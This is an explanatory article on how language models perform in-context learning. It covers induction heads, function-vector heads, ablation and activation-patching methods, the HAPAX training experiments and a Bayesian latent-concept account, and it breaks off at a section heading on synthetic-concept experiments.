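# Latent concept matching in in-context learning, and how many attention heads it depends on

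## In-context learning, attention heads and how their roles are tested

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task specified by examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusted, billions of them in a large model. Each worked example in the prompt is called a demonstration, and the new input at the end is called the query. In-context learning became widely known with GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020 that could translate or do arithmetic after a handful of demonstrations.

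Researchers disagree about how a model with fixed weights learns from demonstrations in its prompt. One account holds that the model mainly finds repeated tokens and copies what followed them. Another holds that it infers a latent concept, a property that explains the demonstrations but is not stated in the prompt, such as the rule of the task, the meaning of a word or the class of a sentence. In latent concept matching, the model selects an answer by matching such a property rather than by matching identical tokens. Researchers also disagree about whether this ability depends on a few specialised attention heads or a great many. Attention heads are small units within transformers, the networks behind most current language models, which contain hundreds or thousands of them.

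### Two example prompts

A prompt for naming capitals might run:

```
France -> Paris
Japan -> Tokyo
Egypt -> Cairo
Kenya ->
```

A model that has picked up the task continues with "Nairobi". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this task among some forty others, by default with "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output instead of the arrow. The paper classes the task as abstractive because the answer isn't in the prompt. In an extractive task, the answer is in the prompt and the model must pick it out, as when the input is a list of five words and the output is the one that names a fruit.

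The other prompt, adapted from Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, sorts sentences by sentiment under invented labels:

```
The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar
We laughed all the way home -> foo
A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo
The room smelled of damp -> bar
I would not go back to that place ->
```

The right answer here is "bar". The task is extractive by the definition above because that token already appears in the prompt. But the prompt doesn't state what "bar" means, and ordinary text doesn't link the word to bad evenings. The model has to detect that "bar" follows complaints and that the last line is a complaint.

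Classification tasks don't fit neatly into the extractive/abstractive scheme. Todd and colleagues list sentiment classification as abstractive, although its two labels, "positive" and "negative", normally appear in the demonstrations. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, sort tasks the same way and list 32 of their 45 tasks as abstractive. Averaging over such a list can obscure the importance of a head that matters for only one kind of task.

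Both prompts repeat the arrow. At the final arrow, a mechanism that looked only for earlier copies of the current token would promote whatever followed the earlier arrows. In the first prompt, it would promote Paris, Tokyo and Cairo, which are all capitals but all wrong. In the second, it would promote "foo" and "bar" equally and so do no better than chance.

### The residual stream and the attention head

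At every token position a transformer carries a long vector, the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token itself, and each layer adds to it. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the stream at the last position after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j},$$

where $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$ in that layer and $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the vector at one position without access to the others. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into one score per token, the logits, and the logits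 into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can take a single head's term and work out how far it pushed the logit of "bar" up or down, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

Only attention heads move information from one position to another, so anything the vector at the final arrow contains about the demonstrations got there through heads. This is why researchers looking for the mechanism have concentrated on them. Heads may not perform the whole task, though, because once that vector holds both "Kenya" and "give the capital", an MLP could in principle produce "Nairobi".

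A head works in four steps. From the stream $x_i$ at the current position it computes a query vector, $q_i = W_Q x_i$ (a different thing from the query in the prompt, despite the name). From the stream at each position $j$ up to and including the current one it computes a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The softmax function turns the dot products of query vector and keys into attention weights,

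$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)},$$

and the head adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at position $i$. The four matrices $W$ belong to the head, and training has fixed them. (Implementations usually divide the dot products by a constant first.) The attention weights are positive and sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. If no position offers a good match, the weight still has to land somewhere.

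In this invented example, an attention head at the final arrow of the sentiment prompt uses vectors of two numbers and can attend to only three positions: a "bar" that followed a complaint, a "foo" that followed a compliment, and the first token of the prompt. In the query vector and the keys, the first number stands for "complaint" and the second for "compliment". The prompt's last sentence is a complaint, so the query vector is (2, 0). The keys are (1, 0) for "bar", (0, 1) for "foo" and (0.5, 0.5) for the first token.

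| Position | Dot product | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bar" | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| "foo" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
| first token | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 0) |

The weighted sum of the values is (0.67, 0.09). If $W_O$ leaves this unchanged and the two numbers are added directly to the logits of "bar" and "foo", the head favours "bar" by about 0.58 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). The margin is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the alternative. A margin of 2 nats makes the correct label about seven times as probable as the alternative.

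### What a head matches and what it produces

If we swap the two values and leave the keys alone, the attention weights stay the same, but the head now favours "foo". If we instead change the query vector to (0, 2), as if the last sentence were a compliment, the attention moves to the other label, while each label token keeps the same value. Elhage and colleagues point out that, in general, which positions a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves.

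The debate about in-context learning often runs the two together. "Copying" describes an output. It leaves open whether the head found the thing to copy by the identity of a token, by the meaning of a word or by the class of a sentence. Gao and Gao describe the heads that read labels in their account as induction heads keyed on a class, a phrase that both camps could claim. Four candidate mechanisms come apart once matching and output have separate columns:

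| Mechanism | Basis of the match | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | identity of the current token with an earlier one | a copy of the token that came next |
| Concept induction head | meaning of a word or phrase | a copy of a meaning, which later layers put into tokens |
| Reader head | class of the query and class stored at a label token | a copy of the label |
| Function-vector head | the task that the demonstrations share | a task signal, from which later layers compute an answer |

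*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines the induction head by its behaviour on repeated random sequences, and this head needs no latent concept. The other three do need one, although "match" describes the last of them only loosely. A function vector is a sum of head outputs that Todd and colleagues average over many prompts with different queries, so it characterises the task rather than the particular case. The capitals prompt requires an output that copying tokens cannot give, whereas copying a label is enough for the sentiment prompt, provided that something other than token identity has selected the label.

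### Ablation, patching and controls

Attention weights show where a head attends, but not whether the model's answer depends on that head. To test this, researchers change the head's output while the model runs and record the effect on the answer.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output. Zero ablation, the crude version, uses zeros as the replacement, while mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts. If half the queries in the set are complaints and half are compliments, the invented head's average output is (0.38, 0.38). This is equal for both labels, so the model loses the 0.58 nats that the head added to the margin on the complaint. Zero ablation would have the same effect on the margin, but it would also remove the 0.38 that the head adds to both labels relative to all other words. Mean ablation keeps that constant part, so it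 comes closer to removing only what varies with the prompt. It also tends to keep the inputs to later layers closer to normal.

Activation patching is more selective than ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, run the model on the first and store its activations, then run it on the second while overwriting one chosen activation with the stored one. The change in the output shows how much of the difference between the prompts that activation carries. The choice of prompts therefore determines what is tested. For example, replacing Kenya with Peru tests which components carry the country, while replacing every capital in the demonstrations with a currency tests which carry the task. Neither comparison picks out components that handle the arrow format or English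 text in general, which ablation would also pick out.

Patching in the invented head's output from a twin prompt whose last sentence is a compliment changes the head's contribution from 0.58 nats in favour of "bar" to 0.58 against. This change of 1.15 nats is twice the effect of mean ablation, even though the head has the same role in both experiments. Effect sizes from different interventions are not comparable without such a conversion.

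Patching can run in two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda stress are not symmetric. In noising, the experimenter inserts an activation from a corrupted prompt, such as one with shuffled labels, into a run on an intact prompt. If performance breaks, the activation was necessary to maintain it. Denoising inserts an activation from the intact run into the corrupted one, and the activation was sufficient to restore performance if performance returns. Todd and colleagues use denoising to search for their heads. They insert a head's average output on correctly labelled prompts into a run on a prompt with shuffled labels and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

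If two heads each carry the task and either one is enough, noising one changes nothing because the other still works. An experimenter who tested heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Researchers call components that take over when others fail backup heads. If the model instead needs both heads, denoising either one alone restores nothing, but noising each in turn shows that both matter. A larger set of heads, or population, can also matter jointly though no single member is necessary, and only interventions on the whole set can reveal this. Even when denoising a component is sufficient to restore the answer, that component may have done little of the computing, because a component in a late layer of the intact run has already received the results of everything before it.

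Showing that information is "decodable" from a model's activations is a weaker finding than either of these. Researchers do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is a complaint. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and identified many kinds of information in activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asked whether the model uses what the probe finds, which much of the early work had assumed. A probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses to test with interventions. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separately measure how far each intervention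 shifts the probe's reading and how often it changes the model's answer. An activation can also influence the output even though a probe recovers little from it, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) points out.

All these interventions damage the network to some degree, so removing any fifty heads may lower performance. The standard control is to repeat the intervention on the same number of random heads. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% without the chosen heads, but only to 75% without the random ones, then 15 of the 20 points are specific to the chosen heads. Gao and Gao draw their random sets from the same layers as the chosen set, which matters because removing heads at different depths may do different amounts of damage, whatever the heads' role. They also confirm each set of heads on prompts that were not used to select it. Heads that rank highest on one sample do so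 partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to new prompts.

### Two measures of in-context learning

Few-shot accuracy, the usual sense of "in-context learning", is the share of queries that a model answers correctly after a few demonstrations. Yin and Steinhardt measure it on 100 prompts per task, each with ten demonstrations and one query.

The token-loss difference measures something broader. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it tends to fall as a text goes on, because earlier material helps to predict later material. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th, positions that they chose, in their own words, "somewhat arbitrarily" within a context of 512 tokens. With the sign that Yin and Steinhardt use,

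$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

If the average loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4, and the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times the probability at the later position. Anything that makes later text easier to predict contributes to this difference, such as a recurring surname, a fixed phrase or the subject of the document. Olsson and colleagues preferred this measure because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, but acknowledged that it does not isolate specific behaviours. Ordinary documents rarely contain a series of demonstrations of an unfamiliar rule, so a head that copies recurring names could affect the token-loss difference a good deal but hardly affect the model's answer to the capitals prompt.

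Accuracy has its own drawback for locating heads, since it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. Removing a head that lowers the margin from 2 nats to 0.5 leaves the answer correct, while removing one that lowers it from 0.1 to −0.1 makes the answer wrong, even though the first head contributed more than seven times as much. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer differences of log-probabilities, such as the margin, for finding which components contribute. They also warn that the model often favours the wrong answer on corrupted prompts, so a patch that only damages the model can make that answer less likely and raise the margin without restoring anything.

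## Copying by token matching, and what remains when it is suppressed

The account of in-context learning as copying starts from a circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Given a sequence of the form A B … A, the circuit raises the probability that B comes next, whatever the two tokens are. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs", so when "Mrs" appears again, the circuit makes "Dursley" more likely.

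### The induction circuit

The circuit consists of two heads. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. At B, it adds a record to the residual stream that the preceding token was A. In a later layer, an induction head computes its query at the second A from the current token, and its keys from the previous-token head's records. The query matches the key at B, which encodes "preceded by A". The value at B encodes B itself, so the induction head adds information about B to the residual stream at the second A, which raises B's logit.

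If $e(x)$ is the vector that encodes token $x$, the score that decides how strongly position $t$ attends to position $j$ is, in simplified form,

$$\text{score}_{tj} = e(x_t)^\top W\, e(x_{j-1}),$$

where the matrix $W$ combines weights from both heads and gives identical tokens a high score. The token at position $j$ does not enter the formula, so the head would attend to that position whichever token stood there. The formula also explains why an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for the circuit. The key has to contain information about a neighbouring position, and only an earlier head can have put it there.

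GPT-2 seems to produce the same behaviour in another way. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and that the induction head then attends to the token after that copy. This is one reason to define induction heads by their behaviour.

Researchers look for these heads with a prefix-matching score, or induction score. They feed the model a sequence of $s$ random tokens followed by the same sequence again, which it cannot predict from its knowledge of language. In the version that Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use, the score of a head is

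$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1},$$

where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention weight from a token in the second copy to the token that came next in the first. With four random tokens, positions 5, 6 and 7 repeat positions 1, 2 and 3, and the sum takes the attention from 5 to 2, from 6 to 3 and from 7 to 4. If these weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the head scores 0.8.

The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head also requires the head to promote the token it attends to, and a head can have one property without the other. One head in their largest model scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying.

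### The phase change in training

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues argued that this circuit might account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, using snapshots of 34 transformers from different stages of training. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed until the end. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, and the training loss curve showed a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change. It occurred in models of every size except those with a single layer, which cannot form the circuit.

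Predictions for repeated text changed most. In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, the models became better at predicting "leys", the last part of "Dursleys", when the name had appeared before. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs".

Two changes that happen together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make the circuit easier to form. They replaced the key at each position with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

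$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1, learned separately for each head. With mixed keys, a head can match on the preceding token without help from another head. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models barely show, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

Ablations gave the most direct evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations only suggestive of how much induction heads contribute, because heads and MLPs may produce in-context learning together. They had no ablations for their large models.

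Olsson and colleagues only conjectured that induction heads supply most in-context learning in large models, and they rated their evidence for this as "medium" and "correlational". They also named a rival explanation, that the phase change may be when a model learns to feed the output of one head into another, which would make many other mechanisms possible along with induction heads. The constant token-loss difference after the phase change doesn't settle the question either, because the model also improves at the 50th token as training continues and may need new mechanisms just to keep the difference at 0.4 nats.

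### Fuzzy matching

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models perform "fuzzy" matching as well as literal matching. Such a head would complete A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. This could work if the vectors in the attention score formula encode meaning as well as identity, because $W$ could then give a high score to two different words with similar meanings.

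They supported the proposal with three heads from a model with 13 billion parameters, all of which met their definition of an induction head on random sequences. One copied text literally. Another, given the same sentence in English, French and German, attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation came next, even where the word order differed. They tested the third head on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the digit depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. This head placed about 65% of its attention from the colon on the correct earlier positions, compared with about 25% for a head whose attention didn't depend on the categories.

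A head that selects a digit based on the categories of two words is matching a latent concept, even though it copies the digit from the prompt. The fuzzy version of the copying account is therefore a form of latent concept matching, and only the literal version is an alternative to it. Three hand-picked examples make it plausible that such heads exist, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them.

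### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated attention heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked all heads by prefix-matching score and mean-ablated the top 1%, then the top 3%. These were about 10 and 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, and about 23 and 69 of the 2,304 in InternLM2-20B. As a control, they ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

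Their abstract tasks used "Foo" and "Bar" as labels. In one, the label depends on whether a string of four letters repeats a pair, as in X H X H. In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". Without demonstrations, both models performed at about chance. With ten demonstrations, the models' accuracies (in %) were as follows.

| Task and model | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% |
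|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Repeated letters, InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, Llama-3-8B | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, InternLM2-20B | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

The largest drop in accuracy from the 1% ablation was 31.6 points, on repeated letters in Llama-3-8B, where ablating random heads lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. Accuracy on the word pairs seems to fall less, but when accuracy is near 100%, the margin can shrink with little effect on accuracy. With five demonstrations, Llama-3-8B starts at 83.1%, and the 1% ablation lowers accuracy by 11 points, compared with 1 point for random heads.

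On ordinary classification tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten demonstrations improved accuracy over none. When they ablated the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B, the model lost 63.8% of this gain on judging whether a sentence is subjective, compared with 11.8% when they ablated random heads. On sentiment it lost 113% of the gain, so it did worse with ten demonstrations than with none. On hate-speech detection, however, ablating the top heads had no more effect than ablating random ones. When they replaced meaningful labels with "Foo" and "Bar", ablating the top 1% lowered the same model's accuracy by around 20% on the three tasks it could still do, and ablating 3% made little further difference.

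Crosbie and Shutova also used a technique called attention knockout to disable only the induction pattern in the same heads. At each position, they set the attention scores to minus infinity, and so the attention weights to zero, for every token that directly followed an earlier token of the same category as the current one. A furniture word could no longer attend to the professions after earlier furniture words, and a colon could no longer attend to the labels after earlier colons.

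Applying this knockout to the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy on repeated letters from 91.3% to 65.3%, nearly as far as full ablation did. In InternLM2-20B, the knockout often lowered accuracy more than ablation did. For example, with the top 3% of heads, accuracy on repeated letters was 61.2% after knockout and 72.5% after ablation. A likely reason is that a head that can't attend to its usual positions must attend to others and may then add misleading information, whereas mean ablation replaces the head's output with an average.

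Crosbie and Shutova concluded that these heads rely on a fuzzy form of matching and copying. The knockout doesn't isolate the fuzzy part, however, because it stops the colon from attending to any earlier label, right or wrong. Matching the colon alone would favour neither label, so if these heads help the model choose, something other than token identity must guide their attention. The word pairs also suggest this, because Crosbie and Shutova left out any demonstration that shared a word with the query. A high score on random tokens therefore does not establish that a head matches by token identity in a real prompt.

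Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that these experiments could not show whether induction heads are the only mechanism at work. Yin and Steinhardt object that ablating top-ranked induction heads also removes some FV heads. Every task also ended in a choice between labels, which the demonstrations had normally already given. The results are good evidence that heads with high prefix-matching scores matter for choosing among such labels, but the experiments did not test tasks like the capitals task.

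### Training without a reward for copying

Ablating induction heads after training cannot show whether the model needed them to acquire its other abilities. Şahin and colleagues (revised 2026) tested this by changing what training rewards. They called their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, the term for words that occur only once in a text.

Normal training lowers the average loss over all tokens. HAPAX leaves out the tokens that an induction head could predict. A token belongs to this masked set $\mathcal{M}$ if it and the token before it have already occurred together, in that order, in the same context:

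$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } 1 < i < j \,\}.$$

The HAPAX loss is the average over the set $\mathcal{U}$ of all remaining positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

In "the cat sat while the cat slept", only the second "cat" is excluded. The second "the" and "slept" still count, because "while the" and "cat slept" are new pairs. The model still receives every token as input.

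Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same 41.7 billion tokens of text, one normally and one with HAPAX. The HAPAX mask excluded 13.2 billion of those tokens, or 31.7%, from the loss.

The mask removes the reward for copying and also actively discourages it. At every position that still counts toward the HAPAX loss, the correct token has never followed the current token earlier in the context. A model can therefore lower its loss by giving less probability to tokens that have. Consistent with this, six of the trained model's ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token that copying would predict, compared with two in the ordinary model.

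At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% below the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 0.8 for prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and the sudden rise in scores did not occur. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model with the same number of masked positions, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The reduced training signal therefore cannot explain the loss of copying.

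Some prefix matching remained, and part of it may not come from any reward for copying. Şahin and colleagues patched the output of one of the ordinary model's layers, which contained a previous-token head, into a model whose weights were still random. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, and some later heads seem to have a slight tendency to respond to their output even before training.

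Before settling on the mask, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads directly. When they penalised the attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. In a smaller model, they reset the weights of every head whose score passed 0.3, and training then produced about three times as many induction heads as usual. As long as copying helps the model predict its training data, its ability to copy doesn't seem to depend on particular heads, or even on the standard attention pattern.

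### Accuracy on extractive and abstractive tasks

Şahin and colleagues compared the two models on 28 extractive tasks with five demonstrations each. The difference was statistically significant on 24 tasks, and the HAPAX model did worse on 23 of those. For example, it correctly picked the first of three words 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

Literal induction cannot solve that task, since the token that followed the previous colon is the previous answer. The HAPAX model's failure may mean that the heads trained by repetition also do other kinds of copying, in which other information guides their attention. The failure may also have a simpler cause. Many words and names consist of several tokens, and once a model has produced the first token of a name from the prompt, the next token is a repetition of the kind that HAPAX discourages. Accuracy at extracting a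 person's name fell from 72.0% to 19.9%.

The results on 34 abstractive tasks were more even. Of 22 significant differences, 13 favoured the HAPAX model and 9 the ordinary one. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so a model can score well by copying an answer from a demonstration. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the test without demonstrations that had the same answer as the query. The HAPAX model then did better on 26 of the 28 tasks that showed a significant difference. The table gives average accuracies in %.

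| Kind of task (number of tasks) | Ordinary model | HAPAX model | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-level rules (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and word meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Word translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence classification and multiple choice (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
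| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The HAPAX model did much worse in the last of these groups than the overall average suggests. When the answer could appear in the demonstrations, accuracy on sentiment was 64.6% for the ordinary model but 17.4% for the HAPAX model, far below the 50% expected from choosing between the two labels at random. The corresponding figures were 32.7% and 5.6% on AG News, where the task is to sort news items by topic, and 20.4% and 5.2% on multiple-choice commonsense questions.

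In these tasks the right answer is often a label that has already followed the same marker in an earlier demonstration. In the sentiment prompt with "foo" and "bar", "bar" has also followed an arrow twice before the final one. Such a label is a repetition under the HAPAX rule, whether a model selects it by matching the arrow or by recognising a complaint. Because HAPAX discourages the repetition however it is produced, it would affect a reader head that matches on class as much as a literal induction head. The collapse is evidence that these tasks depend on copying labels from the prompt, but not that they depend on token matching.

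Excluding the answer from the demonstrations causes a problem when a task has only two labels, because every demonstration then carries the wrong label for the query. On sentiment, the ordinary model's accuracy drops to 2.7%, while the HAPAX model's rises to 36.8%. A model that had only learned to avoid earlier continuations would also improve, without judging the sentence. Some of the 26 results in favour of HAPAX are probably due to this avoidance.

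Word-form and translation tasks give the cleanest comparison, because their answers seldom recur among five demonstrations and the exclusion hardly changes the scores. All eight significant differences in these two groups favoured the HAPAX model. It gave the right past tense in 78.2% of cases, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model, and the right capital in 42.3%, compared with 29.6%. Here too it may benefit from avoiding earlier answers, which induction heads in the ordinary model would promote at each new query. But avoiding "Paris" and "Tokyo" isn't enough to produce "Nairobi", so the HAPAX model must have some other way to find the answer. On most tasks it scored higher with five demonstrations than with one, which suggests that it uses the demonstrations.

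Many of the absolute accuracies are very low. Neither model reached 3% on synonyms or on translation from Polish, and the averages over all tasks are around 20%. A significant difference between 1.2% and 2.4% is weak evidence of how a capable model finds a synonym.

A stricter mask weakens the case further. The tokens for "National" with and without a leading space are different but have similar input vectors, so predicting one from the other could still teach a model to copy. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained another model with a mask that also covered pairs in which both tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.3 to those of an earlier pair. This mask removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss and lowered accuracy on random repetition by 89% relative to the ordinary model.

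The stricter mask also hurt most abstractive tasks. Of the 24 tasks where the two models differed significantly, the model with this mask did better than the ordinary one on only 7. Its average accuracy was 10.9%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model, and its accuracy on sentiment was zero. When the answer was excluded from the demonstrations, it did better on 16 of 26 tasks, but its average of 12.8% was still below the ordinary model's 15.1%. Translation was an exception, with an average of 7.9% compared with the ordinary model's 4.3%.

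One explanation is that abstractive tasks need some of the copying ability that the first mask left in place. Şahin and colleagues offer another, that the stricter mask also removes useful training signal unrelated to copying. They matched their random-mask control only to the first mask, so the results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Copying and the development of other abilities

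The token-loss difference did not track accuracy on abstractive tasks. In the ordinary model it rose suddenly, as Olsson and colleagues had found, while in the HAPAX model it became worse during training. Yet on abstractive tasks where the answer was absent from the demonstrations, the two models learned at similar points in training. Şahin and colleagues then computed the token-loss difference only on texts where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The sudden rise in the ordinary model disappeared, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The rise that Olsson and colleagues observed was therefore mostly the onset of copying, so it is poor evidence that tasks like the capitals emerged at the same time.

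At this scale, the experiment is strong evidence against the idea that a model must abruptly form induction heads before it can learn abstractive tasks. The main comparison used one training run per method, though two more seeds and two 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar trends. The HAPAX model could still copy to some extent, so the experiment cannot show that abstractive tasks need no copying.

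A normally trained model may still use its induction circuits on such tasks, since training that discourages one method may lead a model to develop another. Some evidence for this comes from ablating previous-token heads, which form the first half of the induction circuit. When Şahin and colleagues ablated the top two in the ordinary model, accuracy fell almost to zero. The same kind of ablation did less damage in the HAPAX model, and they suggest that its in-context learning is spread over more components.

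FV heads and concept induction heads also formed in the HAPAX model. On abstractive tasks, FV heads mattered more to its accuracy than the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores.

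## In-context learning as inference of a latent concept

The HAPAX model needed some way other than copying to name capitals. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed one. In this account, a model learns to infer latent concepts because doing so helps it predict ordinary text. It then treats a series of demonstrations as another text with a latent concept.

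### Ordinary text as a mixture of concepts

One example prompt gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". Short biographies tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that recognises a biography from its first sentence can predict the rest better, so training reinforces this ability.

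Xie and colleagues made this precise with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model generates text by moving at random between hidden states and emitting a token from each one. The concept, written $\theta$, sets the probabilities of moving from one state to another. To generate a document, the process draws a concept from a prior distribution $p(\theta)$ and keeps it for the whole document. A language model sees only the tokens. If it has learned this process perfectly, its prediction is

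$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(\text{answer} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The first factor is what each concept predicts for the query. The second is the posterior, the probability of the concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the concept's prior probability times the likelihood, the probability of the prompt given the concept.

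In this invented example, a model has to choose between the concepts "capital" and "largest city". "Largest city" is more common in its training data. The demonstrations are France -> Paris and Australia -> Canberra.

| | Capital | Largest city |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood of France -> Paris | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood of Australia -> Canberra | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Product | 0.162 | 0.0072 |
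| Posterior | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Paris is both the capital and the largest city, so the first demonstration leaves the prior unchanged. Canberra is 90 times as likely under "capital" as under "largest city", which outweighs the prior. If the query is Turkey, and each concept assigns probability 0.9 to its own answer and 0.01 to the other's, the model gives Ankara a probability of 0.86 and Istanbul 0.05. Without the Australian demonstration, Istanbul's probability would be 0.72. The model uses the demonstrations to select the concept and gets the fact about Turkey from its weights.

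### Prompts that do not look like ordinary text

The example doesn't account for the jumps between demonstrations. A biography that has given a nationality normally goes on to an occupation, but the prompt moves to another person. A series of demonstrations is therefore improbable under every concept, including the right one, and the model could infer a wrong concept because that concept happens to make the jumps less improbable.

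Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept $\theta^*$ wins if the evidence within each demonstration outweighs the possible error from the jumps. For demonstrations of $k$ tokens, every other concept $\theta$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is roughly the average number of nats by which the $j$-th token favours the right concept over $\theta$. The two terms on the right bound the error that the unusual starts of the demonstrations and the separators between them can introduce. In the invented example, the Australian answer favours "capital" by 4.5 nats and the French one by 0, so the average would be 2.25 nats if the two kinds of demonstration were equally common. This would meet the condition if the error terms added up to 2 nats, but not 3.

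The sum includes the tokens of the input as well as the answer, so a longer input can help to identify the concept. If another concept is too similar to the right one to meet the condition, its predictions are also similar. Xie and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the extra error in this case shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

These results hold in the limit of infinitely many demonstrations, so they don't show how many a model needs. They also assume that the model has learned its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurred in training.

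### Experiments with synthetic concepts

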